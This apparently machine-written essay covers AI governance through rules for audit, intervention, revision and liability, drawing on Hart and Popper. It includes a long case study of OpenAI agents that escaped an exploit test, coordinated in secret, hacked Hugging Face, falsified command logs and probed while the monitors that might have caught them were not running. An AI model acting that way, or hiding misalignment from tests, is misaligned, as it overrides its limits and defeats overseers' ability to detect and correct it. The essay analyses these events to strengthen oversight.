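# Governing AI systems through rules for audit, intervention, revision and liability

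## What it means to govern an AI system by rules for correcting it

Meta-level governance of artificial intelligence means setting rules for how people inspect an AI system, stop it, change it and answer for the harm it does, as well as rules for how the system itself must behave. Its vocabulary comes from legal philosophy, which distinguishes rules about conduct from rules about rules. Much of its justification comes from political philosophy, particularly an argument about what to do when nobody can be sure the initial rules are right.

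A hypothetical case shows how rules for correcting a model differ from rules for its conduct. A hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients by urgency. Under the hospital's conduct rules, the model must put anyone with signs of a heart attack at the front of the queue and ignore what insurance patients have. Then a nurse notices that older women with chest pain keep ending up in the middle of the queue, and one of them has a heart attack in the waiting room. The conduct rules are enough to establish that the model misjudged her, but they don't specify who may open the records to see how many other patients it has misjudged, who can switch it off that night, what the staff would use instead, who retrains it, who checks the retrained version, and who pays the patient.

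The company that built the model is its developer, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Either might hold any of those powers, as might a regulator or a court. An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a report, so a search through the triage records is an audit only if somebody has defined what counts as a misjudged patient. Triage models are narrow tools, but much of the recent law covers frontier models, which US state laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also covers safety frameworks, which are developers' written and published procedures for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

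Developers can also build rules on conduct into the system itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building AI systems that comply with law, such as a marketing system that makes no fraudulent claims whether or not the law of fraud applies to it. The paper distinguishes this from legal regulation of the people and companies that make and use AI, and argues that one is no substitute for the other. The hospital example supports this, because a model built to respect every medical standard of care can still be wrong about chest pain, and someone outside the model then needs the power to act.

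### Hart's two kinds of rule

The standard account of the distinction between primary and secondary rules comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) calls a rule primary if it requires people to do something or refrain from it, whether they wish to or not. Secondary rules are about primary rules, and set out how people can identify them with certainty, how they can introduce, change or drop them, and how they can establish that someone has broken one.

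Hart explains the purpose of secondary rules by imagining a community without them. It has no legislature, courts or officials, only rules against violence, theft and deception and some positive duties, all maintained by social pressure. A small group with ties of kinship and belief, in a stable environment, might live like this, but a larger one would face three problems. Its rules would be uncertain, because people who disagreed about what a rule was or how far it reached would have no text or official to consult. The rules would also be static. They could slowly grow out of habit or decay through neglect, but nobody could deliberately repeal one or, in the extreme case, even release a neighbour from an obligation. Enforcement would be inefficient, because disputes over whether someone had broken a rule could go on forever and punishment would be left to the injured party or the crowd.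 Hart thinks the lack of final rulings is much more serious than the lack of official punishment, and points out that many societies had a way to settle such disputes long before they had an official monopoly of punishment.

A different kind of secondary rule remedies each defect. A *rule of recognition* specifies what marks a rule as one of the group's own. In its simplest form, it refers to a list carved on a public monument, and people's general acceptance that the inscription settles doubts matters more than the carving. *Rules of change* empower a person or body to introduce new primary rules and eliminate old ones. *Rules of adjudication* empower someone to decide with authority whether a rule has been broken. Most legal systems later add further secondary rules that fix or limit penalties and give judges the exclusive power to order them.

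Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, calls Hart's story a fable rather than history. It shows the parts of a legal system by imagining one being assembled. Gardner draws attention to two points that matter to anyone designing a regime for AI. First, Hart begins the chapter as though every secondary rule conferred a power, but by the end he also includes duties that regulate how other rules operate. A developer's duty to hand its records to an auditor is a secondary rule in this wider sense. Second, the people in the story adopt secondary rules because they hope for certainty, adaptability and efficiency, which they may not get. Similarly, a hospital that sets up a review committee has a rule of adjudication, but this doesn't ensure that the committee will rule well.

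### How audit, intervention, revision and liability fit the scheme

A hospital that has only conduct rules for its triage model is in much the same position as Hart's community. Staff can't tell whether the developer's manual or the hospital's own protocol takes precedence for chest pain. The model's thresholds stay as they were at installation. When a nurse says the model failed and the developer says the nurse entered the symptoms incorrectly, nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

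Audit is closest to adjudication, because an auditor and a judge both compare facts with a standard. But a judge's finding settles the matter, while an auditor normally reports and leaves the decision to someone else. Audit also depends on recognition, since the auditor has to know which standards count. This is awkward with a safety framework, because the developer writes it. Departing from the framework is a breach of law if some law makes it binding, and otherwise only a broken promise.

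Revision looks like Hart's rules of change, but Hart's legislator changes rules, whereas an engineer who retrains a model changes the thing the rules apply to. The hospital could have the model retrained, or it could leave the model alone and require a nurse to look at every patient over sixty who reports chest pain. The power to retrain a model and the power to change the rules for its use are separate, and different people will often hold them.

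Intervention fits Hart's account worst. Its closest equivalent there is the official sanction, which follows a finding that somebody broke a rule. But switching off a triage model punishes no one, and a night manager should not have to wait for a finding of breach before doing it.

Liability combines adjudication with the rules on penalties, but it also needs a primary rule, such as the duty to take reasonable care. Hart pictures an obligation as a chain that binds one party, with the other end held by the community or its officials in criminal law and by a private person in civil law. That private person may choose whether to insist on performance or its equivalent in value. The patient who sues the hospital is therefore enforcing the rules herself, and she doesn't need a regulator to agree that the case is worth bringing.

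Used loosely, the scheme provides three questions to ask about any rule on an AI system's conduct: which text is authoritative, who can change it, and who makes the final decision on whether it has been breached. It offers little guidance on emergencies and no way to judge whether the rules are good.

### Popper's question and the argument from uncertainty about values

The usual argument for putting so much effort into rules for correction, when it could go into getting the conduct rules right, goes back to the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He thought that political theory since Plato had been asking the wrong question, which was who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* records, he asked instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage".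 In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) stressed removal, asking how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view, the merit of a majority vote is that it can dismiss a government, and Popper expressly declines to say that majorities are right, or even usually right.

Governing an AI system by rules for correcting it means arranging things so that a system with bad values or bad judgement does limited damage and can be replaced, rather than asking only which values it should have. The case for this approach starts from disagreement about values. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system is more or less aligned with particular people, not with human values in general. A model can therefore serve its developer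 well and the people it affects badly, and engineering alone cannot settle whose interests should come first. That makes alignment a problem of governance. LaCroix sorts the instruments of governance by what they act on. Liability and safety review boards influence which goals a system pursues, audits and incident reports give people other than the developer access to information, and public consultation affects whose interests count.

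Even if everyone agreed, they could still be mistaken, and they would still be writing rules for situations they had never seen. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) borrows Hart's point that anyone who tries to regulate the future has two handicaps, relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. The hospital didn't know how chest pain in older women would look in its data. It probably also hadn't decided how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more heart attack, because nothing had yet forced the choice.

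Whatever values and rules people put into an AI system, some will turn out to be wrong, and nobody can list the wrong ones beforehand. Mistakes that people can find and correct do less harm than mistakes they can't. On this argument, people should make sure they can correct the system before they settle which values and rules it should have.

*Lessons from the Invention of Law* (Hanazawa, 2026), an essay written in dialogue with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets out this view plainly, though it is better read as a statement of the position than as an authority for it. Hanazawa argues that law has carried the errors of every age, including slavery and the denial of the vote to women, and has lasted because people could change it. Hanazawa also suggests why AI might be a special case. Printing spread information and bureaucracies carried out decisions, but each was involved in only part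 of the process by which a society corrects itself. AI can take part in all of it by selecting information, identifying objections, assisting judges and drafting amendments. If its role is opaque and a few organisations control it, people may believe they are correcting the system when they have lost the ability to do so. Hanazawa would let AI serve as a witness in this process but never make the decisions.

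Hanazawa's essay overreaches in claiming that nobody can definitively determine wrongness any more than rightness. The argument is better without this claim, because if it were true, no change could count as a correction. Popper's version assumes only that people are fallible, and allows that they can recognise a failure once it has happened. Hospital staff don't need a theory of the good to see that the woman in the waiting room should have gone in first.

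### Corrigible systems and correctable institutions

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition not to resist correction by the people entitled to correct it, while *correctability* is an institution's capacity to find and correct errors in an AI system or its rules. Research on corrigibility goes back to "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. According to Hanazawa's summary, the paper analysed mathematically the design conditions under which a system would not resist human intervention. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because a system built to pursue a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or rewrites the goal, so resisting correction can serve the goal.

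A perfectly corrigible system can still go uncorrected. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that could easily switch to another system, but where no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint about the present one. The triage model is a scoring program and does not resist correction, but if that hospital used it, the nurse's report of the pattern could be filed without review, and the older women would keep waiting.

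In the reverse case, a second hospital has a diligent committee, a budget for audits and the authority to suspend anything, but it runs its wards with a more capable AI agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test. This scenario is plausible, since the research that Kolt and colleagues survey includes systems that recognised safety tests and systems that at times concealed their misalignment. The audits find no problems. Every part of the institution does its job, but the error survives because the institution relies on bad evidence.

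Tran gives the example of another hospital, where an oversight committee can order the system suspended but staff have no safe way of working without it. Following the order would endanger patients, so correctability takes more than authority. Tran calls the institutional side of correctability "authoritative corrigibility". It requires a route for recording evidence, access to someone responsible, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry out the decision. Tran also uses the term "retained option value" for the alternatives an organisation still has after committing to a technology. Good evidence of it includes a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the old procedure. A list of other vendors or a contract clause allowing termination is weak evidence.

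The two properties depend on each other. Corrigibility means accepting correction from the people entitled to give it, and only an institution can decide who those people are. If a model accepted changes from anybody, someone with a stolen password could alter it.

### Four objections

Preferring correctability is itself a value judgement, which seems inconsistent with an argument that starts from uncertainty about values. Hanazawa concedes the point but replies that people who lose the means of correction also lose the means of defending everything else they value, whether they are liberals, religious conservatives or utilitarians. This is a good reply to anyone who expects to be on the losing side sometimes, but it won't persuade a party that is certain of its values and confident of staying in control, because that party would lose nothing by locking its values in. Popper's answer to such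 a party is openly moral. He objects that even a benevolent dictator takes away other people's responsibility for their own affairs. The argument for correctability therefore rests on a value, though one that people with very different politics can share.

Correctability does not always outweigh other values. Tran notes that spare staff, migration tests and fallbacks cost money and can reduce short-term efficiency. In an emergency department, delays can also harm patients. "Correctability first" is defensible as a rule against giving up the ability to correct a system, but it would be hard to defend as a demand for maximum checking at every step. Agreement on fair procedure has limits too. LaCroix points out that people who all accept how a decision was made may still have given the system a poor proxy for what they wanted, and may still be unable to see what it is doing.

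Oversight of an AI system can lead to a regress, because if the model needs an auditor, the auditor needs a supervisor, and the supervisor needs somebody else. Gardner sets out a version of this puzzle in the philosophy of law, in which a lawmaker must be qualified by some law, someone already qualified must have made that law, and so on up past the constitution. Hart's next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, answers it by following a chain of legal authority to its end. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order authorised it. The order is valid because a statute authorised the minister, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule supplies a test for that last rule, which is neither valid nor invalid; courts and officials simply use it. Hart compares calling its validity an unproven assumption to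 saying that we assume but can never demonstrate that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. Whether such a rule exists is a question of fact, which can be answered by looking at what officials do.

A correction regime's chain of authority doesn't have to go on forever, but it has to end in something people actually do. If courts and officials generally ignore the written arrangement, nothing gives it authority.

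Hart's answer addresses the auditor's authority but not its reliability. People who ask "Who audits the auditor?" often want to know how anyone can tell whether the auditor is any good, and no accepted practice settles that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Popper's remedy for rulers as balancing their power against other powers, which suggests that institutions can check one another instead of each answering to a higher one. For example, a regulator can inspect the auditor, a court can review the regulator, and patients and reporters can watch all of them. But if they all get their information from the same developer, they can all be wrong in the same way.

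Corrections can also make things worse. A hospital board might change the triage model to shorten the queue and make it more dangerous, or a government might use its power over AI systems to silence critics. In a passage that Gardner discusses, Hart counts adaptability, certainty and efficiency as immense gains from organised legal power. But he warns that those who hold this power may use it to oppress people whose support they don't need, in a way that a simpler society could not. Popper grants that votes can go wrong, even on the gravest matters. The defence is that a bad correction can itself be corrected, as long as it leaves the means of correction in place. Popper therefore makes one exception to majority rule, which is that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the arrangement that lets people dismiss a government. Hanazawa would put nothing wholly beyond amendment,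 but would make correctability extremely hard to remove. A regime has to choose between these positions whenever it sets out how people may amend its own rules.

Popper's other safeguard is to keep changes small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this piecemeal engineering, which means reforming one institution at a time, watching the effects and adjusting, because nobody can tell which change caused which effect after a sweeping reform. If the hospital moves only the threshold for chest pain, it can learn about the effect from next month's queue. It couldn't separate the effects of replacing the model, the vendor and the night staff in the same week.

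The hardest objection is that some harms are irreversible. If the woman in the waiting room dies, the audit, the retraining and the damages all come too late for her, and a large enough mistake might leave nobody able to correct anything. Correction still protects the next patient, but that is not enough. Popper's 1945 question was about limiting damage as well as removing rulers, and irreparable damage is the kind that most needs limiting in advance. The argument for correctability therefore requires some firm rules on conduct, which should be strictest where an error would be permanent or would destroy the means of noticing it. It also favours maintaining the alternatives Tran describes, so that a hospital can act on the first sign of trouble without waiting for proof. The triage model should have run for some months on old records, where it could hurt no one, before it sorted any patients.

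## A worked case: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another without authorisation, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four of its private code repositories.

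Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest, about one in twenty, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and tester, so it held nearly every power that the hospital and its supplier divided between them in the earlier example.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the first request from one agent to others came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal server asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

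On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym that were using the server to pass messages, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out. The next day, responders investigating the outage found signs that an intruder had administrator control of the server, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

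OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time in those six weeks. But according to its report, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the agents' message board or see what it meant, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had identified it in June. The leaders treated the outage as a software flaw, fixed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker, JFrog, and let the same research model continue the test. OpenAI itself lacked the route that Tran requires from the evidence to someone responsible. A rule that only gave OpenAI's staff authority to stop a test would have made no difference, because they already had it.

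### From the attack to the public statement

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, cut off the intruder, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

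Just after noon UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd account activity on the company's research network, which agents in later test runs were breaking into. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a computing cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

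OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July, two days after the alarm but eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents on the internet. The statement didn't mention the sightings in May and June. AI executives pressed for more details, and on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put off journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the full account on 26 August. Platformer points out that no law required it to publish that much detail.

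OpenAI's report describes notifying Hugging Face and JFrog but does not mention notifying a regulator, and LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it "far from clear" that incident-reporting laws required OpenAI to do so. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, as the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports.

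### What OpenAI halted

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed even though OpenAI had complete control of its own computers.

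OpenAI's staff gave all these orders. A bill introduced on 23 July would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order such a shutdown, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI quarantined the research model by encrypting it and cutting off its own researchers' access. This reduced the risk of another escape, but it also meant that nobody could rerun the model to find out what had triggered its behavior. A regime that gives one body the power to quarantine a system and another the power to investigate it will face the same conflict, so it needs a way to keep a copy that investigators can use safely.

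### The outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account of the break-in. It invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by three investigators. They planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They also had more than 70,000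 of the agents' messages and files. To test whether the larger set was complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

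OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. That left out the first messages in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own network, which set off the alarm on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
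- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour, which OpenAI asked them to add

Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Their scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's staff did, so the account of the decision on 27 June to let the run continue relies on OpenAI's own statements.

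OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to be published, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

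The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of them. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of words or word fragments. The three gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they were slow to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. Its analysis also tended to favor the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies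 in its analysis, but doubted they would have caught one.

### Whether "independent" is the right word

The harshest criticism of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* came from readers on the forum LessWrong. One commenter called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another wrote that "this cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people next time, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. A third was grateful for the report and thought it much better than having only OpenAI's version.

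The investigators' footnotes support some of this. METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

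The investigators reached their own conclusions but did not control their access, so "independent" is too strong a word for the arrangement. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July. It does not cover OpenAI's decisions because the terms kept the investigators from assessing them, so the omission is no evidence that those decisions were sound.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR called for investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, led, or at least reviewed in depth, by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Retraining a model without parts of that data would also help show which parts mattered. All this could take weeks or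 months. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model or trace its behaviour back to its training.

OpenAI did that tracing itself. It found that one of the training runs behind the model had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that the agents probed more as the run went on. This explanation is plausible, but no outsider has checked it.

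Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued in remarks reported by Common Dreams that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like this one. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had a tool that would probably have caught the agents. Its chain-of-thought monitors are AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI calculates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been by about 10 July,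 nine days before the alarm that started the response.

The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident and adjusting its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. Even an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June nobody did.

OpenAI's new rule for responders deals with that more directly. When the most severe alerts come in, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In August it was still building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

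OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributes its tighter safeguards partly to the abilities of Astra, a model it was then preparing, so the incident may not explain the whole delay.

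The test also needed fixing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some were probably impossible, and an agent that never gives up will keep looking for another way to pass. OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

The evidence since August is mixed. METR's *Updates* reports, under 22 October, that a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two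 more hours before anyone stepped in. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, OpenAI had become much better at detecting problems but was still slow to stop them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request was not based on a court order or a fixed scale of damages.

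The case puts five questions to anyone designing a regime:

| Question | What happened here | What a regime has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders check the records? | Three people did, by invitation and within limits that OpenAI set | Whether access depends on the developer's consent |
| Was a report legally due? | Unclear; OpenAI chose what to publish and when | Whether the duty covers models still in testing |
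| Who could have ordered a stop? | OpenAI's staff, who decided against it on 27 June | Who else may order one, and on how much evidence |
| What had to change? | The monitoring, the test, the model's training and the handling of warnings | Who checks the changes before work restarts |
| Who pays? | Unsettled | Whether the victim has to prove carelessness |

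## Deciding who may inspect, stop and change a system

A regime has to assign five powers over an AI system before anything goes wrong: inspecting the system, ordering a stop, approving a change, hearing an appeal and awarding compensation. People have no time during an incident to argue about who holds them. For each power, the regime's designer names a holder and sets out what triggers the power, how much evidence the holder needs, how soon the holder must act, and who can review the decision.

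Naming who may inspect, stop or change a system is easier than making sure they use that power well. OpenAI's on-call staff already had the power to stop the ExploitGym run in June and didn't use it. Without a deadline, a complaint can go unanswered for a year, and without a review process, nobody can overrule an official who shuts down a system that has nothing wrong with it.

### A table of powers for one hospital

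Here is how the hospital with the triage model might assign its powers. The time limits are only illustrations.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Evidence needed | Deadline | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Hospital's patient-safety office | Any complaint from staff or patients, or a quarterly check | None beyond the complaint | Records open in 2 working days | Health regulator, if anyone refuses access |
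| Stop the model in this hospital | Senior nurse on duty | One patient placed dangerously low in the queue | Reasonable suspicion | At once | Safety office, within 72 hours |
| Stop the model in every hospital | Health regulator | The same error in two hospitals | Records from both | 5 days; the order lapses after 30 unless renewed with reasons | Court |
| Approve a change | Clinical committee with no members from the developer | Retraining or a new threshold | Test results on old records, split by age and sex | 10 working days | Health regulator |
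| Hear an appeal | Reviewer appointed by the regulator | A patient, nurse or developer disputes a decision | The records and the written reasons | 30 days | Court |
| Award compensation | Court, or the insurer by agreement | Injury to a patient | That the error probably contributed to the injury | 6 months for the insurer's offer | Higher court |

The nurse can switch off the model on suspicion alone, but the committee has to see test results before approving a retrained one, because a mistaken approval can do more harm than a mistaken shutdown. If the nurse switches off a sound model, staff sort patients by hand for a few nights, which is slower but safe as long as they have practised it. A committee that approves a badly retrained model could put patients in danger for months.

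Each deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the holder misses it. If the safety office says nothing for 72 hours, the triage model should stay off, because the hospital has a fallback and only one hospital is affected. But the regulator's order lapses unless the regulator renews it, because it covers every hospital in the country, some of which may have no trouble with the model, and a regulator with good evidence can easily renew it.

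The developer supplies the test results but doesn't judge them. It has a right to appeal, because a hospital that regretted its contract might be tempted to find a safety problem to get out of it.

### What the main laws grant

Few of these cells have an equivalent in the main AI laws. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Whom it covers | When duties start | Who enforces it | Which powers it grants |
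|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | Inspection only through what developers publish and report |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tiers | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Inspection only through what developers publish and report |
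| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tiers | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency for registration | Inspection by an outside auditor |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | 1 January 2029 for compulsory registration | Government Operations Agency runs the register | None over developers; the laws settle who may offer audits |
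| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems, by level of risk; providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems | European Commission and national authorities | Inspection, stopping, and some control over changes; a right to complain and to an explanation |

Published guides disagree about when duties under the Illinois law begin. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The annual audit requirement begins in 2028, as does the safety framework requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But National Law Review lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the duties that begin in 2028, so a developer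 that relied on its guide could miss a year of required reports.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems because the law's technical standards were late. The kinds of system listed in the Act, including those used in hiring, were due to comply from August 2026 but now have until December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

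The three state laws on frontier models wouldn't apply to the hospital's triage model, which is far too small. The EU Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, so a hospital in Lyon would have duties under it that a hospital in Chicago doesn't have under the Illinois law, even if both bought the same model.

None of the state laws expressly lets an official halt a model. Illinois comes closest, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, a form listing the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. But the penalty for ignoring this rule is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Violating other duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The EU Act does let authorities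 restrict a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The state laws don't require approval for changes either, though Illinois developers must publish a report when they release a substantially modified model. The EU Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but the provider usually carries it out itself.

None of these laws sets up a way to compensate victims, either. The Illinois Act creates no right for private people to sue over violations, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws. An injured person would have to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

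California's two newest laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state credential auditors as independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, though an audit may help them limit their liability.

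Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Nine days later, his Executive Order N-9-26 brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year and convened a group of experts to recommend how California could strengthen its AI safety laws. According to Mondaq, the order also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The governor published the expert report on 18 November. Its recommendations give nobody a new power unless the legislature passes them or an agency adopts them under its existing powers.

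### Whether federal law overrides the state laws

Federal pre-emption means that a valid federal law displaces state law on the same subject. As of December 2026, no act of Congress pre-empts state laws on frontier models, so developers have to plan to comply with them.

President Trump has tried to discourage such laws. National Law Review reports that he signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it can't repeal the law. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls strong opposition from the administration.

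Congress could settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. The bill would set a uniform national standard with compulsory audits and incident reports. Developers might prefer weaker requirements. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leaders of top AI companies met Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. Newsom has also asked for national rules, but he wants them to be "robust".

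Illinois, California and New York already have provisions for accepting federal rules in place of their own. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must look for federal rules at least as strict as the state's and name them on its website. A developer can then declare that it will follow those rules instead, and if it breaks them, it also violates the Illinois Act. According to Morrison Foerster, only Illinois requires the federal rules to include an independent audit. A weaker federal law would not qualify, but it could still override the state law if Congress wrote it to do so.

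### Two tests of whether a power is real

A statutory power can be useless in practice. In early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both national authorities that the AI Act requires.

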